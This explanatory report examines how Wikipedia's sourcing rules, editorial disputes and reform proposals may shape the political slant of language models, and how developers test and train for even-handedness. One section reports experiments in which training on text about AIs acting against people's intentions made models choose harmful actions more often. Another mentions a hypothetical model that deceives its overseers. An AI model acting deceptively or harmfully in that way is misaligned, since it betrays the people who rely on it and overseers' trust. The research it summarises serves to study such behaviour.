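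Wikipedia's editors did vote to ban Gerard from editing about a related subject, the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2021 *The New York Times* published a critical article about Alexander, and Gerard said he had sent its reporter a large amount of material. He then worked on Alexander's Wikipedia article and resisted adding responses that defended Alexander. The editors voted for the ban even though Gerard denied a conflict of interest and asked his critics for evidence from his Wikipedia edits.

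In that dispute, an editor had listed critical responses to the *Times* article by several outlets and writers. Gerard replied that none of them was a reliable source. Yet one had appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which Wikipedia's editors rate as reliable, according to TracingWoodgrains. Editors could still have excluded the piece under the rule on due weight, as a minor opinion, but not because of the magazine's rating.

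The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. Gerard had strong views and outside involvement that should have kept him away from some of these articles, and at least one citation was much less independent than it looked. But many of his sourcing decisions applied the rules as written, so this evidence doesn't show that they were generally wrong. A hostile editor can still apply the rules more strictly to one group than to another, and each edit may look acceptable on its own.

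### Which version would a model learn?

Wikipedia's article on LessWrong has changed since the essay. It now opens by describing the site as a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI, and credits it with a prominent role in discussions of alignment and existential risk. Oliver Habryka, whose team runs the forum, believes the essay led editors to fix several articles.

Habryka later complained about a separate article on the wider rationalist community and asked for a reasonable Wikipedia editor to improve it. At the time, the article described rationalists as avoiding "emotionality, or political correctness." It now describes them as using insights from academic fields to form true beliefs and achieve their goals. Some editors considered the request canvassing, which means notifying selected people to influence a decision, and used it to argue against the changes.

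A model may still learn the older descriptions. Olmo 3's Wikipedia snapshot is from March 2023, before these changes, when the LessWrong article still had its section on neoreaction.

Olmo 3's Wikipedia snapshot is even more outdated on AI risk in general. It predates the May 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of experts and public figures, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also predates the 2024 experiments on deception and everything editors added in 2026. The model could have learned about some of these events from web pages, but its Wikipedia text would have presented AI risk as a less prominent concern than the current article does.

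Web text also includes forum posts, preprints and company reports that Wikipedia's editors exclude. These can enter a corpus directly, and they may contain far more words about AI risk than Wikipedia does. A model may therefore learn an argument from LessWrong that Wikipedia's editors could not cite.

### Can text about AI change how a model behaves?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reports the most relevant experiments, which tested whether training a model on text about AI systems behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly itself. This could happen because an assistant has to predict what an AI would do next, and its training text contains many descriptions of what AIs do.

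The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI in their training data. Some models received extra synthetic documents in which AI systems acted against people's intentions, while others received extra documents in which AI systems behaved well. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could act acceptably or harmfully, and measured how often the models chose the harmful action.

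Training on extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%, while training on extra documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what each model read. It also means that people who write detailed warnings about deceptive machines could make a model slightly more likely to act deceptively. The results suggest addressing this by adding examples of good behavior instead of removing the warnings.

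The experiments are much weaker evidence about Wikipedia. Their synthetic documents were numerous and portrayed AI consistently, while an encyclopedia article attributes predictions to named people and includes objections. In their work on animal welfare, Brazilek and Dunn found that hedged wording changed a model's preferences less than assertive wording did, and the same might hold for AI risk. The experiments also used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones, which go through more extensive post-training.

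### Does that tell us what models say about AI risk?

The results from *Alignment Pretraining* concern how models behave, so they do not show whether training a model on text about AI risk makes it express more worry about that risk in conversation. A model could behave safely in every test and still tell users that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and another could dismiss the danger and then deceive its overseers.

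To measure a model's stated views on AI risk, researchers would have to ask separately how likely AI is to cause human extinction and whether a 10% chance would justify stopping development. They would also have to check whether the model calls people who worry about extinction "safety researchers" or "doomers." Its answers and wording could suggest alarm on one of these measures and little concern on another.

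A model's answers might also shift if a user claims to work in AI safety, as they did when users stated their politics in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests.

Post-training is a particular problem on this subject because developers train their assistants on how to discuss AI and have a commercial interest in the answers. Users may ask whether a developer's own products are dangerous.

No study appears to have isolated Wikipedia's effect on models' answers about AI risk. Researchers could test for it by training two copies of a model on the same web text, adding the LessWrong article from before the 2024 essay to one copy's data and the current article to the other's, then asking both what the forum is known for. Comparing existing models with different training dates would be easier but less informative, because the newer ones may also have learned from the essay and the arguments that followed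 it.

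## Would changing Wikipedia's rules or the training of models reduce the slant?

People who want less slanted answers from language models can try to change Wikipedia, the text developers choose for training, or the outputs they reward in post-training. Changes to Wikipedia have attracted the most political attention, but they affect a model's answers least directly, because pretraining and post-training come in between.

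### Sanger's proposals for Wikipedia

In 2025 Larry Sanger published Nine Theses on how to reform Wikipedia. Three of them would directly change what articles say about disputed subjects.

In *Enable competing articles*, Sanger argues that Wikipedia has a "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive" outlook and proposes allowing competing articles on the same subject. Whoever started an article would decide who could edit it and declare its framework, meaning its audience, its acceptable sources and the range of opinions it treats as respectable. Sanger's examples include frameworks for Catholicism, Sunni Islam and modern Chinese public discourse. A draft would become public once it met set criteria, which might include differing from existing articles by at least 25% and having at least three contributors.

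Sanger opposed this idea when a colleague suggested it for Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, because there were too few writers, but he now thinks there are plenty. Readers could learn something by comparing a Catholic article with a secular one, but a model might not. If developers stripped out the framework notices along with other markup, the model would receive contradictory statements with no indication of whose they were. The balance between views would also depend on how much each group wrote. The Chinese framework would draw on official state publications, and Waight and colleagues showed experimentally that training on state-scripted text can change a model's answers.

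The second proposal, *Abolish source blacklists*, would discard the perennial sources list and let editors cite a wider range of outlets, as long as they attributed controversial views. Sanger argues that the list delayed coverage of stories that disfavored outlets reported first, such as the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19. He overstates the restrictions in places. For example, he counts much of the Anti-Defamation League's material as deprecated or blacklisted, although editors only downgraded the ADL on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

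This proposal might achieve little. In the invented debate about the voting age, letting editors cite the *Courier* again would raise the opponents' share of the passage from 20% to 25%, when about half the public agrees with them. That closes only a sixth of the gap, because the rest comes from the press as a whole. Grokipedia is a rough real-world test because it dropped Wikipedia's rules, and the news outlets it cited most in rewritten articles still leaned left.

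In-text attribution could help models more. Most training corpora leave out footnotes, so a model is more likely to learn where a claim came from if the article names the newspaper in the sentence. Editors could do this more often without abolishing the list.

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger calls for a return to the principle that articles should not take sides on contentious subjects, even if one side dominates academia or the mainstream media. He objects, for instance, to the article on Donald Trump stating in Wikipedia's own voice that Trump made many false and misleading statements. Attributing such judgments to sources might weaken the stance a model learns, since Brazilek and Dunn found that hedged passages left models with weaker preferences than assertive passages did.

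This would improve articles on questions of value, but Sanger also lists the articles on climate change denial and alternative medicine as biased. If editors could not state in those articles which claims the evidence supports, a model would learn less from them. Sanger accepts that no encyclopedia can represent every view, and that a text is neutral only relative to some range of opinions. Editors would still have to choose that range, and they would probably argue about it instead.

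### Why did editors ban Sanger?

Sanger also tried to change Wikipedia from the inside by proposing WikiProject Intellectual Diversity in 2026, a group of editors who would bring a wider range of views to the site. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, this mostly meant right-leaning views, and the project's goals did not break any rule. But while editors debated whether to recognize the group, Sanger posted a link to the debate for his 91,000 followers on X.

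The post noted plenty of support and opposition and did not tell anyone how to vote, but canvassing also includes choosing a sympathetic audience. An administrator had warned Sanger about similar behavior two months earlier.

On June 22, 2026, the administrator who closed the discussion of Sanger's conduct found a "clear consensus" for a ban. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the closing statement, which cites canvassing and a general view that Sanger was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also thought he was calling for "outing," or exposing volunteers' identities. Some proposed barring him only from certain subjects or policy discussions, but those options did not reach consensus.

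An administrator imposed the ban before the minimum 72 hours had passed, and another reinstated it once they had. Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. One editor, Randy Kryn, argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough, since other editors had easily defeated Sanger's attempt to repeal a rule. Others replied that revealing administrators' identities would endanger them, because repressive governments have jailed editors whose identities became known.

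### Do the existing rules suffice?

Even if Sanger broke the canvassing rule, he could still be right that articles are slanted. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* addresses that claim. Its author, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, says that popular articles are generally good but less prominent ones get too little attention. The author has recently repaired bias in articles on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and LGBTQ rights in Nigeria, among others. The author argues that the due weight rule works because disputes push editors to find better sources, and that the remedy for bias is more patient editors.

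Adding more editors is a good way to fix articles that break Wikipedia's rules, but it does not address any lean that comes from the sources themselves. It might still help models on obscure subjects, where one article can be a larger part of the available text.

The Wikimedia Foundation's working group on neutrality drafted a standard that English Wikipedia already met, so the standard is unlikely to change what models learn from English articles. It could matter more in the many language editions that have no formal neutrality policy, if their editors adopt and enforce it.

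### What did the government inquiries achieve?

Republican officials in Washington opened three inquiries into Wikipedia in 2025. In April, Ed Martin, the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. *Trump's D.C. Prosecutor Threatens Wikipedia's Tax-Exempt Status* (Kaminsky, 2025) first reported the letter. Martin gave the Foundation until May 15 to respond, according to The Signpost (2025).

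In August two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, asked the Foundation for documents on organized manipulation of articles. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) gives AI chatbots' reliance on Wikipedia as one reason for concern. Mace's press assistant told JNS that by late October the Foundation was talking to the committee but had not satisfied the request (*Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*).

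Senator Ted Cruz made the connection to AI more directly that October. In a letter included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he criticized the perennial sources list and wrote that every major language model has been trained on Wikipedia. That may well be true, but it does not show how much weight developers give Wikipedia or how Wikipedia affects the models' answers. A Foundation lawyer said the letter did not legally require the Foundation to hand over documents, according to Evotek's *Wikimedia Foundation Offers Wikipedia Primer After Ted Cruz’s Bias Claims*.

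None of the three inquiries appears to have changed a Wikipedia rule. Legis1 reports that the Foundation did hire a firm to lobby the federal government in the second quarter of 2026. Such inquiries also carry a risk, because if officials could pressure editors into rating an outlet as reliable, articles would partly reflect the government's preferences, and models could learn those too.

A later congressional request, the *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026) from Representative Lawler's office, asked companies which data sources they use to train and refine their models. Full answers would let researchers calculate how much weight Wikipedia has in commercial models.

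### Changing the training data

Developers do not need Wikipedia's consent to change how they use its text. They have already tried several relevant changes, but usually for reasons other than reducing the slant.

| Change | Has anyone tried it? | Evidence about political slant |
|---|---|---|
| Give Wikipedia less weight | Yes, in Olmo 3 | No test isolates the effect |
| Add another encyclopedia | Yes, by fine-tuning finished models on Grokipedia | Left-wing users' advantage in debates nearly disappeared |
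| Add other language editions | Yes, in LLaMA, which used 20 languages | No test isolates the effect |
| Balance or remove political text | Apparently only a proposal | None |
| Label documents by source | Yes, to make training more efficient | None |

Giving Wikipedia less weight in a pretraining mix like Olmo 3's would do little to reduce the slant, because Wikipedia is already such a small share of the mix. It could have more effect in mid-training, where some developers have given Wikipedia a much larger share. But the developer would have to replace it with other text, which might be more slanted.

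Adding a rival encyclopedia has the best experimental support, from Elbouanani and colleagues' tests with Grokipedia. A developer using this approach would also import Grokipedia's weaker sourcing and whatever slant it has. Adding other language editions of Wikipedia would bring in material drawn from different national presses, but some editions have fewer editors to check the text, which can cause serious problems, as it did on Croatian Wikipedia.

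Choosing a target for filtering is not simple. Ceron and colleagues labeled 3.84% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning. If the target were equal shares, a developer would have to remove (3.84 − 2.17) / 3.84, or about 43%, of the left-leaning documents. In the example answers for post-training, where the shares were 2.27% and 0.36%, the figure would be 84%. That is still less than 2% of all the examples, so starting there would remove little data.

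Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents are only one possible baseline, and a classifier that misses many left-leaning documents would not reliably achieve that balance. Removing all political text would avoid having to choose a baseline, but a model needs that text to explain what each side believes. Some slant would remain either way, because a document that looks neutral can still use one side's vocabulary.

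Developers could keep the text and label it with its source. A model could in principle learn from these labels that a phrase is typical of certain outlets. Gao and colleagues labeled web pages with their domain names but didn't test the model for political slant. But a model trained this way would still have to select a wording when a user asks a question without naming a source.

### How do developers test for even-handedness?

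Post-training shapes a model's answers most directly, and it can correct a slant even when no one knows its source. Developers have built tests for this stage. Anthropic's public test gives a model paired requests from opposing sides of a dispute and checks whether the model helps with both or declines both. OpenAI scores single responses for five kinds of bias.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's test on several models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. A model with a high score may still have a political lean. For example, it could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans but give mostly Democratic answers to a survey.

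Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, looked for a subtler problem they call covert political bias. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it wrote a long critique of the religion's doctrines and institutions. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed many of the harms on extremists or particular interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

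The researchers built 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each topic. They then used a language model as a judge to produce two scores:

- Sentiment consistency is higher when a model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both topics in a pair.
- Helpfulness consistency is higher when a model answers requests on all the topics directly and substantively.

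A model needs to do well on both scores. If it hedges every answer, it can do well on the first and still be useless. It can also do well on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants, even though each answer is slanted.

### What did consistency training change?

Phan and colleagues used the same two ideas to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Some prompts simply rewarded helpful answers. For the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on the topic. It then placed each of Qwen's responses on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the training program calculated:

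reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance was highest at 3, the midpoint between Gemini's two answers. Multiplying the scores for balance and usefulness prevents a model from getting a high reward for balance alone. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced but useless response would receive 1 × 0 = 0, whereas adding them would give it half the maximum reward.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
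|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

A small model thus overtook much larger ones on both measures. The comparison favors it because the training and the test used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, although the researchers used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the test. Qwen's score on Anthropic's test also rose, from 82% to 98%. This result is more convincing because the requests in that test differ substantially from the training prompts.

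Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

The training may not carry over to every situation. The topics come mainly from American and Western politics, and each test is a single exchange, so the tests would miss a model that adjusts to a user's politics over a long conversation. The midpoint also depends on Gemini. If its left-leaning answers were extreme and its right-leaning ones mild, the training would reward responses that were still left of center. The researchers checked the quality of the answers across several models but did not compare the answers with examples written by people.

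### Equal treatment and evidence

A model that treats sides alike may still fail to weigh their claims by evidence. Suppose a user asks for criticism of two governors from different parties. A jury convicted one of bribery, while the other's worst scandal was a late tax payment. A model that criticizes both equally harshly misleads the user. If it judged both governors by the same standard, it would criticize the one convicted of bribery more harshly.

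Treating opposing views equally is sensible for questions of value, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, but on questions of fact it can produce false balance. Wikipedia's due weight rule guards against this only if the sources reflect the evidence.

Phan and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say their method targets only the contested gap between left- and right-leaning framings and leaves consensus positions alone. They also note that the midpoint may not be the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead imitate a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate and recommend policies. That would bring a model closer to considered public opinion, but such opinion can also be wrong about facts.

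To test whether a model weighs evidence well, researchers would need factual questions with established answers, because paired requests can't show this. Some of the questions would need to be politically awkward for the left and others for the right. If a model made more mistakes in one direction, that would be a problem even if its essays were even-handed.

### Can models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy?

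Developers could also ask a model to neutralize training text or its own answers under Wikipedia's policy. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this, using sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed for neutrality between 2004 and 2019. Each model received either the original or the corrected version. Half the sentences were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

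The best combination of model and prompt classified 64% of sentences correctly as biased or neutral, and the average was 58%. Including the text of Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium labeled too few. Models often relied on obvious loaded words, and marked one sentence as biased because it reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. Evidently, training on Wikipedia's articles had not taught these models to judge neutrality as its editors do.

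GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones that editors had also cut. It changed about 14 words per sentence on average, compared with about 4 for editors. It also added more words than it deleted, while editors did the opposite. In one case, an editor only deleted "unfortunately," but the model rewrote other parts of the sentence too.

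Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites without revealing who wrote them. The participants considered the model's version more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. Some may have mistaken smooth prose for neutrality, but the model was sometimes more careful than the editor. In a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, the editor changed "can treat" to "treats," while one of the model's versions said "claims to treat."

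The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better. The task is also hard for people, and each "correct" answer is one editor's judgment, taken without the rest of the article. More importantly, the study covers only biased wording. A model that neutralizes every sentence could still give one side too much space, because due weight depends on what the sources contain.

### Keeping AI-written text out of Wikipedia

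If editors let models rewrite many Wikipedia articles, later models would learn from those articles and could pick up the earlier models' wording habits, along with any errors and slants.

404 Media reported that Wikipedia had banned AI-generated content by June 2026. One editor said that reports about language models were overwhelming the volunteers who handled them. 404 Media also found that AI translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences to articles. The ban seems mainly intended to reduce workload and errors, but it also helps protect future training data.

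That protection is only partial. Editors have to recognize AI-written text before they can remove it, which is hard when the prose is fluent and sounds neutral. Developers also have models write training text, as the K2 Team did. A ban on AI-written text in Wikipedia can't stop models from learning from one another, but it can preserve a large body of text that people wrote and argued over in public.
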